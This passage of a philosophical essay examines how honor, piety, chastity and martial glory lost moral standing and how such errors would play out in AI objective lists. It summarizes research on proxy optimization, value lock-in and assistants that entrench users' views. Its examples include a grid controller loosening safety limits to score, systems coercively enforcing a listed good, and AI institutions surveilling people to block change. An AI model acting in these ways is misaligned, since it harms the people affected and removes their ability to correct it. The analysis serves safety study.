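A speaker can reject a moral word and still understand it, which counts against MacIntyre. Wilde knew quite well what "blasphemous" meant. Väyrynen thinks that a person could grow up using "chaste" with approval, decide the approval was a mistake, and still predict how the Pope would use the word. Her grandchildren may never learn to use it at all, and MacIntyre's account describes them better than her.

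### Williams on knowledge that reflection destroys

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams (1985) argues that people can lose moral knowledge by thinking about it. Williams was a critic of Anscombe and had no wish to restore Catholic sexual morality. He imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members rarely ask general questions about how they live. They skillfully use thick concepts and correct one another's mistakes.

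A woman in such a village might know that her neighbor is chaste. She has good evidence, and she would take the judgment back if she learned that the neighbor had a lover. A. W. Moore makes the same point about infidelity in *Williams on ethics, knowledge, and reflection* (2003). To accuse someone of infidelity is partly to condemn him, but the accusation is mistaken if he never broke an agreement.

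Williams's conclusion follows from three claims:

1. People in an unreflective society can have moral knowledge of this kind.
2. Reflection tends to unsettle the concepts in which they express it. Once the villagers ask why anybody should care about chastity, some of them will stop thinking in those terms.
3. Reflection doesn't, at least at present, give people new moral knowledge to replace what they have lost.

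Critics have called the idea incoherent. If the woman's judgment was true, it should still be true after she has thought about it, and if it wasn't true, she never had knowledge. Moore replies with an analogy. On a wet Monday a person knows that it is raining today. On Tuesday he can no longer think of Monday's rain as today's, but he hasn't discovered a mistake. Reflection, Moore suggests, can similarly prevent people from returning to a moral point of view they have left. He defends Williams again in *More on Williams on ethical knowledge and reflection* (2023).

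The analogy helps answer the charge of incoherence but makes the loss look small. On Tuesday the man can still say that it rained yesterday, so he has kept the fact. The woman can still say that her neighbor had no lover and that the village would have called the neighbor chaste. If Väyrynen is right that the praise is separate from the description, she can no longer say only that her neighbor deserved praise for it. Supporters and critics of chastity disagree about whether she ever knew that, and Williams's argument can't settle their disagreement.

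Williams thought a return to unreflective life was impossible, and he didn't recommend it. He believed some ethical knowledge could survive reflection, and that people in decent social conditions could live confidently by their values without claiming to know those values were correct.

### Goods that suited their conditions

Queloz and Krishnan write in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein* that Williams took an anthropologist's interest in thick concepts and their point. If a concept was useful in circumstances that have ended, neither the people who used it nor their descendants who dropped it were necessarily wrong.

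Honor is the best example of a good that was useful under conditions that have since changed. Buchanan and Powell attribute the southern culture of honor to settlers who herded livestock. In a region without effective law, a herder who tolerates insults may soon lose his animals to thieves, so a reputation for violence protects his family. In a town with police, the same reputation mostly gets people killed. Chastity had a comparable use before reliable contraception. Piety fits less well because sacrifices never kept cities safe, though shared rituals can help members of a group recognize each other and know whom to trust.

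But a rule can suit its conditions and still be wrong. Buchanan and Powell insist that bad rules often help a group to survive, and that some help only the people in charge. For example, they accept the account that footbinding began as a way for wealthy men to be sure who had fathered their children.

People also valued some of the old goods for more than their usefulness. A herder's reputation is an instrumental good if it is valuable only because it deters thieves. But Achilles wanted glory for its own sake, and Aquinas thought that worship perfected the human mind. An account that values glory and worship only for their usefulness implies that both men were mistaken about the most important thing in their lives, even if it was reasonable for them to live as they did.

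A defender could reply that some final goods exist only in certain settings. Nobody could play brilliant chess before chess existed. Similarly, glory might have been worth having for its own sake in Homer's world but be unavailable in ours. Williams makes a similar point when he says that nobody today could really live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so there is little point in asking whether those lives were better than modern ones. He was less willing to set aside the question of whether past societies were just.

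This reply works only for ways of life that no longer exist. A young woman can still become a nun, and hundreds of millions of people pray every day knowing that their neighbors don't. They have to decide whether chastity and piety are worth having now, and telling them that people were right in the thirteenth century and are right today doesn't help them decide.

### Four tests for each good

The arguments so far suggest four tests.

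1. Did the good rest on a false factual belief? Both Buchanan and Powell and MacIntyre trace moral rules to beliefs about how the world works. If a belief was false, people had reason to give up whatever depended on it.
2. Did its costs fall on people with no say? This comes from Buchanan and Powell's condition about horrific costs and one-sided benefits. A yes supports the case for progress.
3. Does it survive informed reflection by those who lived by it? Williams and MacIntyre both give special weight to people who know a way of life from inside. A yes supports the case for loss.
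4. Does another good now do its work? If so, people have lost less by its demotion.

| Good | False factual belief? | Costs on people with no say? | Survives reflection? | Another good does its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor | Mostly no. Duelists knew that winning showed only skill and luck. | Partly. Gentlemen risked their own lives, but women and enslaved people suffered for other people's honor. | Disputed. Wellington disliked dueling but fought. Sommers and Krause defend honor without the duel. | Mostly yes. Dignity and the law protect people from many insults. Disputed: whether dignity makes anyone brave. |
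| Martial glory | Partly. Conquest sometimes paid, but many Europeans before 1914 wrongly believed that peace ruined nations. | Yes. Conquered people, captives and conscripts had no choice. | Disputed. James wanted to keep the martial virtues and abolish war. Some soldiers still hope for lasting fame. | Partly. Sport and science offer fame, and duty gives soldiers a reason to defend their country. |
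| Chastity | Disputed. Hume's concern about paternity was reasonable in his time. The Christian reasons depend on Christian beliefs. | Yes, under the double standard. Women and children born outside marriage bore most of the shame. | Disputed. Wollstonecraft wanted men to be chaste too, and Anscombe defended chastity. Most Americans accept premarital sex. | Mostly yes. Honesty and loyalty support fidelity. Disputed: whether they explain why marriage should be exclusive. |
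| Piety | Disputed. Impiety doesn't ruin harvests, but people disagree about whether God exists. Duty to parents depends on neither belief. | Yes where rulers enforced it. Mostly no where adults worship freely. | Often yes. Many believers know the arguments against religion. Disputed: whether their upbringing decides the matter. | Partly. Medicine and pensions provide security. Disputed: whether anything could replace a relation to God. |

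MacIntyre would object that these tests are not neutral, and he would have a point about what was lost. But the captives in a Roman triumph would have thought it a defect that they had no say, even if the general did not, and a test that gives weight to their opinion is hard to dismiss as merely modern.

The second test counts more heavily against martial glory than against the other goods. For chastity and piety, most of the harm to unwilling people came from enforcement. The authorities in Edinburgh could have let Thomas Aikenhead live and gone to church as before. A monk can be chaste and pious without hurting anyone, but Achilles can't win glory without killing people. A soldier who defends his country has a good answer to this, since the invaders chose to attack, but that answer depends mostly on the justice of the defense rather than the value of glory.

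The third test is the hardest to apply. People have a motive to approve of a religion they stay in and to disapprove of one they leave. Many people who don't value honor or chastity never considered and rejected it. They grew up after it had lost its standing, so their indifference is weak evidence either way. The best witnesses are people who have seriously lived both ways, such as converts and former believers, and they disagree with one another.

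A good's defender may also pass the first two tests and still be unable to compare what people gained with what they lost. Buchanan and Powell admit that improvement in one area can come with decline in another, and that the two may have no common measure. For example, parishioners who once walked the village boundaries together are now free to stay at home without harming their harvest, but some of them may miss the walk.

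The fourth test can't settle the matter for a final good, meaning one worth wanting for its own sake. A paid companion might do everything for an old man that his friend used to do, such as driving him to the doctor and playing cards with him, but the old man would still have lost his friend. If honor or piety was valuable only for its effects, a good replacement leaves nothing to regret, but if people were right to want it for its own sake, they have lost something even where the replacement works perfectly.

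## What an AI system does with a good that should not be on its list

People can disagree for centuries about whether glory is worth having, but a designer who gives an AI system a list of goods has to decide how much glory counts, even if the answer is zero. The simplest way to do this is to give each good a weight and build the system to get the highest total score. The designer can then make the mistake of omitting a good, such as friendship, or of including one that doesn't belong, perhaps martial glory.

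Developers seldom state their objectives this explicitly. They often train systems on people's rankings of possible answers, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, notes that researchers often work on value alignment without specifying what they mean by human values. But explicit weights make it possible to calculate the loss from each mistake.

### Five goods and a budget

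Suppose an AI system has 100 units of resources to divide among five goods. Its designer gives welfare (how well people's lives go) a weight of 0.4, honor and piety 0.2 each, and chastity and martial glory 0.1 each. How the system divides the resources depends heavily on how it combines the five goods into one score.

One rule takes the logarithm of the amount of each good, multiplies it by that good's weight, and adds up the results. The logarithm creates diminishing returns, since doubling a good adds the same amount to the score whether there was a little of it or a lot.

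1. Spending one more unit on a good raises the score by roughly the good's weight divided by what the system already spends on it.
2. The system therefore moves resources toward goods for which this ratio is high, and stops when the ratio is the same for all five.
3. The ratios are equal only when spending is proportional to weight. The weights add up to 1, so each good's share of the budget equals its weight.

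If people later stop wanting honor, piety, chastity and glory, the system will still spend 60 percent of its budget on them, whatever their prices. If the price of glory falls to a tenth of what it was, the system spends the same 10 units on it and gets ten times as much.

The other rule is a weighted sum without logarithms. The first unit of a good counts as much as the millionth, so the system puts all its resources into whichever good has the largest product of weight and output per unit of resource. The table assumes that a unit of resource produces ten times as much glory as it does of any other good.

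| Good | Weight | Spending with logarithms | Output per unit | Weight × output | Spending with a plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.4 | 40 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Honor | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Piety | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chastity | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Martial glory | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 |

The system spends its whole budget on glory, even though glory shares the lowest weight on the list. It would do so whenever a unit of glory took less than a quarter as much of the budget as a unit of welfare. Glory would probably take much more of the budget than that if the system had to win real wars, but it might not if the system measured glory by medals and victory parades.

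Not all of the 60 units in the logarithmic case are wasted. If piety has only become optional, money for churches still benefits people who want to attend. Some of what the system does for honor may also protect people's dignity.

Pursuing a good that people have rejected is worse than wasteful. Suppose the system enforces chastity with informers and fines, and each unit it spends this way takes away freedom worth three units of welfare. The 10 units it spends on chastity then cancel 30 of the 40 units of welfare it produces. The system does this harm by pursuing its objective as designed, so a more efficient system would do more of it. The harm also depends on freedom being missing from the list, because the system then gives no weight to what people lose. If the designer added freedom, the system would probably enforce chastity less, but it would still count chastity as a gain.

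### What happens to goods that are missing

Researchers have studied goods wrongly left out of an objective more than goods wrongly included. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers to people who draft contracts, since both must put their intentions into terms that can guide someone or something else, and a lot gets lost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; NeurIPS 2020) works out what a system does to the things its objective leaves out.

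In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about many features of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included feature and raise its score, so it would not have settled yet.

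Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two in the objective, because well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose.

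A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, trade-offs between features must eventually stop being worthwhile, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records reviewers' doubts about how well the results apply to real systems.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks the second theorem misses what makes omission harmful. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but a system maximizes only happiness and ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. People who started with 3 units of each have lost a good deal, while those who started with 2 of each are slightly better off, because beauty could not fall below zero. The theorem also requires that things can get worse without limit, but omission does harm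 even when there is a limit.

Neth proposes a simpler condition. An omitted good must be above its minimum now, and any world in which it fell to its minimum must be worse than the present one. This is very plausible for friendship and freedom, but less so for front seats at civic celebrations, which Aristotle counted among the tokens of honor. Neth adds that these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the damage will appear.

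### Wrong entries and wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people always prefer more of every feature, so in their model no listed feature can be a mistake. But Neth points out that their first theorem requires only that the system's objective rise with each listed feature, whatever people value. The theorem therefore also holds for a list that includes martial glory. If that list omitted friendship, the system would reduce friendship to its minimum and use some of the freed resources to increase glory.

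Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study AI systems whose objectives include everything people care about but weight it wrongly. For example, a restaurant's system might have an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They call an outcome efficient if no feature can increase without another decreasing. They prove that if any efficient outcome is bad for people, then some objective that includes the right features but weights them wrongly leads to it. The proof shows that such objectives exist, but they note that it does not show how likely training is to produce one.

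A wrongly included good is an extreme case of a wrong weight, since its weight should be zero or negative. It falls just outside this part of the model, which assumes that people want at least a little more of everything listed. A system with a complete list at least reaches an efficient outcome, but one that also pursues glory may not, in which case people could have more welfare without giving up anything they value.

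A railroad example in the same paper is closer to the case of a wrongly included good. A system controls two switches, which allow four outcomes. People value the best at 0.9, two slower ones at 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash at 0. A system that agrees with them about the first three but values the crash at 1 will crash the trains. Agreement on most outcomes gives little protection, because a maximizer chooses the outcome it values most, even when it values that outcome by mistake.

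The result most directly relevant to the four goods is about a system that treats means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The ordinary state is worth 0 per step. From there the system can try to reach an intermediate state, worth −1 per step to people, and then a goal state worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state.

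Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the system needs a hundred steps on average to leave the ordinary state. If it always moves on from the intermediate state, people gain about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of what the goal is worth. The system then scores 5 per step by staying there and only about 1.03 by moving on. So it stays, and people lose 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result in this world.

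Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state world even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect, if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. The theorem covers only that world, but they expect trouble wherever the real goal is hard to reach often and the means is easy to repeat and bad in itself.

Chastity meets both conditions quite well if, as Hume thought, it is a means of getting children raised. Raising a child takes many years, while neighbors can shame a woman at any time. Parents had less reason to shame their daughters once contraception improved, but a system that counted chastity as an end would have no reason to stop shaming them.

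A good that should not be on an AI system's list can get there without anyone writing it down. A common way to teach a system what people want is to train it on their choices, and Marklund and colleagues show that a system trained this way can treat a step toward a goal as the goal itself. They cite an experiment in which a system learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and the trained system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A system trained on the choices of parents in 1900 might similarly treat chastity as something they wanted for its own sake. Some parents did want it for its own sake, which makes the mistake harder to detect.

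### How long the list should be

Adding an entry can repair an omission, but it can also introduce a mistake. Suppose a designer thinks there is a probability *p* that a candidate, such as piety, really is a final good. Leaving it out costs *O* if it is one, and including it costs *W* if it isn't. The designer should include it when

*p* × *O* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *O*)

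If leaving out a final good does three times as much harm as wrongly including something, anything with more than a 25 percent chance of being a final good belongs on the list. The designer should then expect many of the doubtful entries to be wrong. If wrong inclusion does three times as much harm as omission, because the system would enforce the supposed good on people who don't want it, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and the list will probably leave out some real goods.

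The rule helps only with mistakes the designer already suspects. Aquinas would have given the worship of God a probability close to 1, so no plausible threshold would have kept it off his list.

Neth makes the related point that any objective people can write down leaves out too much, because one that covered everything that matters would be too complicated. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that, for a sufficiently capable system, no practical amount of detail makes a fixed objective about outcomes safe. A designer would have to identify safe outcomes without knowing which ones the system could bring about, and so might need to specify millions or billions of them.

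In one example, a system that runs an electricity grid gets a reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a much larger blackout. The designer can forbid this once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many such possibilities to forbid them all in advance.

The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except those in the same known group. That assumption is too pessimistic for a list of goods. A system can learn something from a word like "friendship" about countless situations that nobody has described. The same is true of "chastity", so if it is on the list by mistake, the mistake will affect just as wide a range of situations.

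### Small weights and caps

A cautious designer might keep the doubtful goods but give them small weights. This works well if the objective adds up the logarithms of the goods, because a good with a weight of 0.01 then gets 1 percent of the budget. It works less well with a plain weighted sum. Cutting glory's weight there from 0.1 to 0.01 means only that glory takes the whole budget once it yields more than forty times as much per unit of budget as welfare, instead of four times. A capable system searching for easy ways to raise its score might find a way to produce glory that efficiently. The three-state world is another reason to be wary of small weights, because the mistaken reward there was small compared with the reward for the goal.

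Giving small weights to doubtful goods also undervalues real goods that look doubtful at the time. In 1700, many English gentlemen would have been confident that honor belonged on the list and doubtful that freedom for atheists did.

Caps on spending prevent a single good from taking everything, but they have to be well chosen. Suppose no good in the table may receive more than 25 units. With a plain sum, glory, welfare, honor and piety get 25 each. Three-quarters of the budget now goes to goods people later drop, which is better than all of it but worse than the 60 percent under logarithms. If the designer instead caps only the four doubtful goods, at 5 units each, glory gets 5 and welfare gets 95. This is much better, but it requires the designer to know which goods are doubtful. Capped spending can also still do harm, since five percent of a national budget would pay for a large morality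 police.

Another approach limits how hard the system pursues its whole objective. Cross and colleagues favor designs such as quantilizers, which choose from the best-scoring fraction of actions, say the top tenth, instead of always taking the best one. This makes extreme results less likely. But if glory is cheap, most spending plans in the top tenth will still put a lot of money into it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information about what people want can make them better off, if the designer restrains the system by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' law. It guarantees that a suitable combination of objective and restraint exists, but the designer still has to find it.

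Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest requiring the system to keep everything outside its objective at current levels. This would help with chastity, since a system that may not reduce people's freedom can't do much to enforce chastity. It would not help with glory, because welfare is on the list and the system could still take resources from welfare to pay for parades. Neth doubts that anyone could build a system that holds unmeasurable things constant.

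Neth also considers switching a system off when things start to get worse. He assumes that people can tell whether life is improving even if they can't say by how much. That is reasonable for many goods left off the list, such as friendship, because people notice when they lose their friends. It is less reasonable for a good that was wrongly included, because people who share the designer's mistake will think things are going well and leave the system on, as a medieval bishop would have done if he saw full churches and busy monasteries.

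### Writing "esteem" instead of "honor"

A designer could also choose more abstract words. A list with "esteem" in place of "honor" would not commit the system to dueling, and would not have needed to change when gentlemen stopped fighting duels. Similarly, Finnis lists "religion" but means a concern with ultimate questions. "Loyalty" could replace "chastity", and "achievement" could replace "martial glory".

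Listing goods in abstract terms protects against some mistakes, because much of what people abandoned was a particular way of pursuing a good. But someone still has to decide what each abstract word covers. In 1750, a gentleman asked to explain "esteem" would have said that a man who refuses a challenge loses it. A system that used his explanation would promote dueling even though dueling was not on its list. The mistake would also be harder to find, because everyone who read the list would approve of it.

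Abstract goods are also harder to measure. A system can count duels, but it has to track esteem through signs such as compliments or votes, and it may then produce the signs without the esteem. The most abstract list would have one entry, "whatever is good", which would never be wrong but would give the system no guidance.

Moderate abstraction seems best. "Esteem" is safer than "honor" if the system can learn how people who disagree about honor use the word, not only how its designers do.

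### How often listed goods fall

The 60 percent in the worked example comes from a list of four goods that lost standing and one that didn't. It is not an estimate of how often goods lose standing, since honor, piety, chastity and martial glory are in this history because they lost it.

To estimate how often goods lose standing, someone would have to take whole lists from the past and follow every entry. Aristotle's list in the *Rhetoric* includes friends, wealth, children, a happy old age and good luck, all of which most people still want. Good birth has clearly lost standing, and honor has partly lost it. Of Franklin's thirteen virtues, chastity has fallen furthest and silence has probably fallen too, while justice, sincerity and industry have kept their standing. Most entries on these two lists have lasted, but two lists are a tiny sample, and people may have preserved and reprinted them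 partly because they still find them sensible.

A low rate of wrong entries would be reassuring for a system with diminishing returns on each good. If entries with a tenth of the total weight turned out to be wrong, it would misdirect about a tenth of its resources. A system that maximizes a plain sum could misdirect all of them because of a single wrong entry, if that entry were easy enough to produce. If each entry had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a list of five would have a 23 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, and a list of twenty would have a 64 percent chance. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Piety and chastity lost standing partly for the same reasons, so a designer who is wrong about one is more likely to be wrong about the other.

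## How AI systems could fix present values in place, and how lists might be revised

A mistake on an AI system's list of goods does less damage if people can correct it later. Honor, piety, chastity and martial glory lost standing because people changed their minds, raised their children differently, or died and were succeeded by people with different views. Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change, would stop this kind of revision. AI could cause it by protecting a goal someone has chosen from later change, or by repeating people's present opinions to them until they stop considering alternatives.

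### A goal with permanent guardians

In the fourteenth century BC, the pharaoh Akhenaten ended the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, the disc of the sun. He tried to erase other gods' names, and he called one of his buildings "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and pulled down many of his monuments. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest that Akhenaten might have prevented this if he had had the means, and argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would provide them.

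They think such AI could preserve an institution's goals, such as having people revere a particular religion.

1. It would keep an exact record of the goal. People reinterpret scriptures, but the institution could store entire AI minds that judge new cases as its founders wanted. With error correction and copies in many places, the record could last for millions of years without an accidental change.
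2. It would keep its staff loyal. AI systems would do all the work. If their values seemed to drift, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and follow its judgment, or let many copies vote. It could also keep its systems away from arguments that might change their minds, and in the extreme case put a stop to philosophy.
3. It would prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already had far more military and economic power than everyone else, it could watch people closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival institution.

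Past rulers died, and their successors often had other ideas, but AI systems would not need to die. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that the succession of new leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Deaths have mattered a great deal for piety, at least, since much of the recent decline in American religion came from the deaths of older believers.

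Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is feasible and do not predict that anyone will do it. They are less certain about the second step than about the others, partly because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a goal. They also think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could not later change. But the founders would not have to decide everything at the start, because they could make a society stable for a few decades and use that time to make it more stable.

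Finnveden and colleagues say that global value lock-in has happened when powerful actors hold only a narrow range of the values they might have held and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They admit that this definition covers both a society that decided rashly and one that has thought hard and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind. The thoughtful society could come to value chastity again if somebody made a good enough case for it, whereas nobody in power in the rash society would listen.

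### Hearing one's own opinion back

Lock-in could also happen without anyone choosing it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn them again. In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate the same quantity, such as the share of adults who pray every day.

1. Each person makes her own observations, which contain random errors. She tells the AI her estimate and how sure she is.
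2. The AI combines everyone's estimates and tells everyone the result.
3. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what she said herself. She becomes surer than she should be, and the next round begins.

Suppose *n* people consult one AI. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight *a*, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight *b*, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The errors then feed on themselves when

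*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

If both weights are above 0.1 in a group of 100 people, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer and new observations no longer correct it. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

The formula seems to make lock-in almost unavoidable with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group gets larger. The people in the model also never talk to one another, and their question has a right answer they can observe. Nobody can observe how much honor is worth, so the model applies to the four goods only by analogy, at best.

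Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies consulted an "authority" that they treated as an expert, though its only information was what they had said. On all four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. Opinions about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people may be harder to sway than a small language model.

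Their evidence from real users is mixed. It comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers picked out the concepts that concerned morality, politics or religion and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among people who used GPT-4 but rose among people who used GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

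Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops happened and call for randomized experiments. The measure also reflects people's values only indirectly, since a devout man who stops asking a chatbot about scripture may pray as often as before.

### How an assistant can hold a user's values back

A personal assistant could slow moral change even if it served its user faithfully. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this for a population in which everyone has such an assistant. All three work at Google DeepMind. Their model uses these quantities:

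| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The user's present values |
| M | The assistant's model of the user's values |
| E | The environment: the values that would serve the user best under present conditions |
| A | The average values of the user's neighbors in a social network |
| α | How strongly the assistant pulls the user toward M |
| λ | How fast the assistant updates M to match V |
| w_learn | How fast the user learns from the environment |
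| w_soc | How strongly the neighbors influence the user |
| w_explore | How large the user's random changes of mind are |

At each step the user and the assistant change as follows:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V) + w_soc(A − V) + w_explore × random noise

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

In the main simulations V, M and E each consist of 60 numbers, but one number each is enough to show how the simulations work. In this example, 1 stands for a gentleman's full commitment to the code of honor and 0 for indifference to it. The example leaves out the neighbors and the noise, and sets α to 0.3 and w_learn to 0.1. The assistant's model is frozen at 1 (so λ is 0), and the environment has moved to 0 because nobody respects duelists any more.

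A user who starts at 1 falls to 0.9, then to 0.84, then to about 0.80. He stops where the two pulls are equal:

0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V, so V = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

Without the assistant, he would have gone to 0. By the same arithmetic, if the assistant's model is frozen at 0 and conditions come to favor honor again, the user stops at 0.25. A frozen assistant therefore hinders a good's return as much as its decline.

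The result depends on the freeze. If the assistant updates its model at a rate of 0.1, the user does eventually reach 0, but he needs 24 steps to get halfway instead of 7. An environment that keeps moving leaves him permanently behind, by a distance of

(α + λ) / (λ × w_learn) × the environment's speed

If the environment moves by 0.01 per step, he ends up 0.4 behind it with the assistant and 0.1 behind it without. Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, increasing α always increases the total error, so the best fixed α in this model is as close to zero as possible.

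In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, users with strongly aligned assistants also took longer to recover from a sudden change. They kept using the assistants in the meantime, because an assistant that is outdated in the same way as its users still seems to understand them. The researchers call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding any remaining disagreement.

People also help shape the conditions they live under. If institutions follow average opinion at a rate of 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, social change from outside causes happens at half its natural speed without assistants and at a fifth of its natural speed with them.

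As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose letting α vary, so that the assistant's pull weakens when the user's values are far from those that suit the environment and returns to normal once he has adapted. In a simulated shock, a user with a constant α of 0.8 stays near his old values, while a user with an adaptive assistant moves away from them. But if only α changes, M stays near the old values and the assistant pulls the user back once α returns to normal. The assistant therefore also has to update M faster during the change. Nobody can measure the distance between a person's values and the ones that would serve him best, so a real system would need a proxy for it.

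Values can fit their environment well and still be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues say that their model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values may protect people when the change is harmful. In Germany in 1934, an adaptive assistant would have given less weight to its users' old scruples at a time when their neighbors depended on those scruples.

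The model also assumes that nobody is born or dies, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this makes it reasonable only within a generation. But piety declined in many countries because young people never acquired their grandparents' habits. A child with no settled values has no old ones for an assistant to preserve, but she may learn her first values partly from the assistant.

### What current models value

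What she would learn depends on the values the models already express. Researchers use the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other runs from a concern with survival to self-expression. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an evaluation that placed five GPT models on this map. All five were in the secular, self-expressive corner with Scandinavia and western Europe, whatever country the prompt mentioned. The language of the prompt may matter more, since *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing it can move a model's answers significantly toward a particular country's opinions.

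A comparison based on psychologists' moral foundations found a similar pattern. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short stories about wrongdoing with people's ratings of the same stories. The models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated harm, unfairness and interference with liberty as more serious, and disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty.

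Sanctity, which some psychologists call purity, is the closest of these to piety and chastity, since *IROTE* (2025) describes it as including spirituality and chastity. According to *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), religious people, conservatives and members of collectivist cultures give loyalty, authority and sanctity more weight than others do. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 25 populations that found they differed most on the same three values. So models depart from the human average, toward the secular and liberal side, on the values people disagree about most.

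AI models probably under-represent people who rank piety high. Tomašev and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which training on human feedback made models reflect the opinions of religious and older Americans less well. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) argues that models are likely to leave religion out of everyday moral advice, because religion commits people to a particular community and models tend to favor concerns that everyone shares. This would be a large omission, since many people still rank religion high.

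Behavior in practical tasks is less consistent. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) had people and models edit an email to make it more professional. The email's signature quoted the Quran. People kept the quotation 46 percent of the time. GPT-4o and three other models always or almost always kept it, Claude 3 kept it 27 percent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 never did. Deleting the quotation may reflect only strict standards for work email. Developers have since replaced all these models.

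The evidence on honor is weaker because none of these measures assesses honor. A duelist could be loyal to his regiment and respect his superiors without caring about insults, or the reverse. Models that give little weight to loyalty may also give little weight to honor, but someone would have to test that.

A model can represent a value that it seldom endorses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of 14 models as they processed moral scenarios. They subtracted the average activity for other scenarios from the average for scenarios about sanctity, which gave them a direction that represents sanctity inside the model. Adding that direction to the model's activity shifted its moral judgments predictably, and the same method worked for loyalty and authority. The concepts therefore remain in models even if training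 has made them less influential, and a developer who wanted a more pious model could build on them.

A model probably would not detect it if piety regained its standing among people. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B could predict how survey answers had changed between an older and a newer year. On the importance of religion, it underestimated the change in the United States, predicted none in Australia, overestimated it in South Korea and got the direction wrong in India. The title of *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) refers to the same problem, that models represent differences between countries better than changes within one.

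### Training on nine centuries of change

Most alignment methods train a system on people's preferences at a single point in time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, propose training it on how preferences change. They adapted Llama 3 models using texts from 1221 to 2022, producing a small and a large model for each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of their time, and the researchers describe each model's values with 19 numbers. An AI system then faces three tasks.

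- **Follow:** the values change from century to century, and the system has to keep up.
- **Predict:** the system has to match the values of later centuries too.
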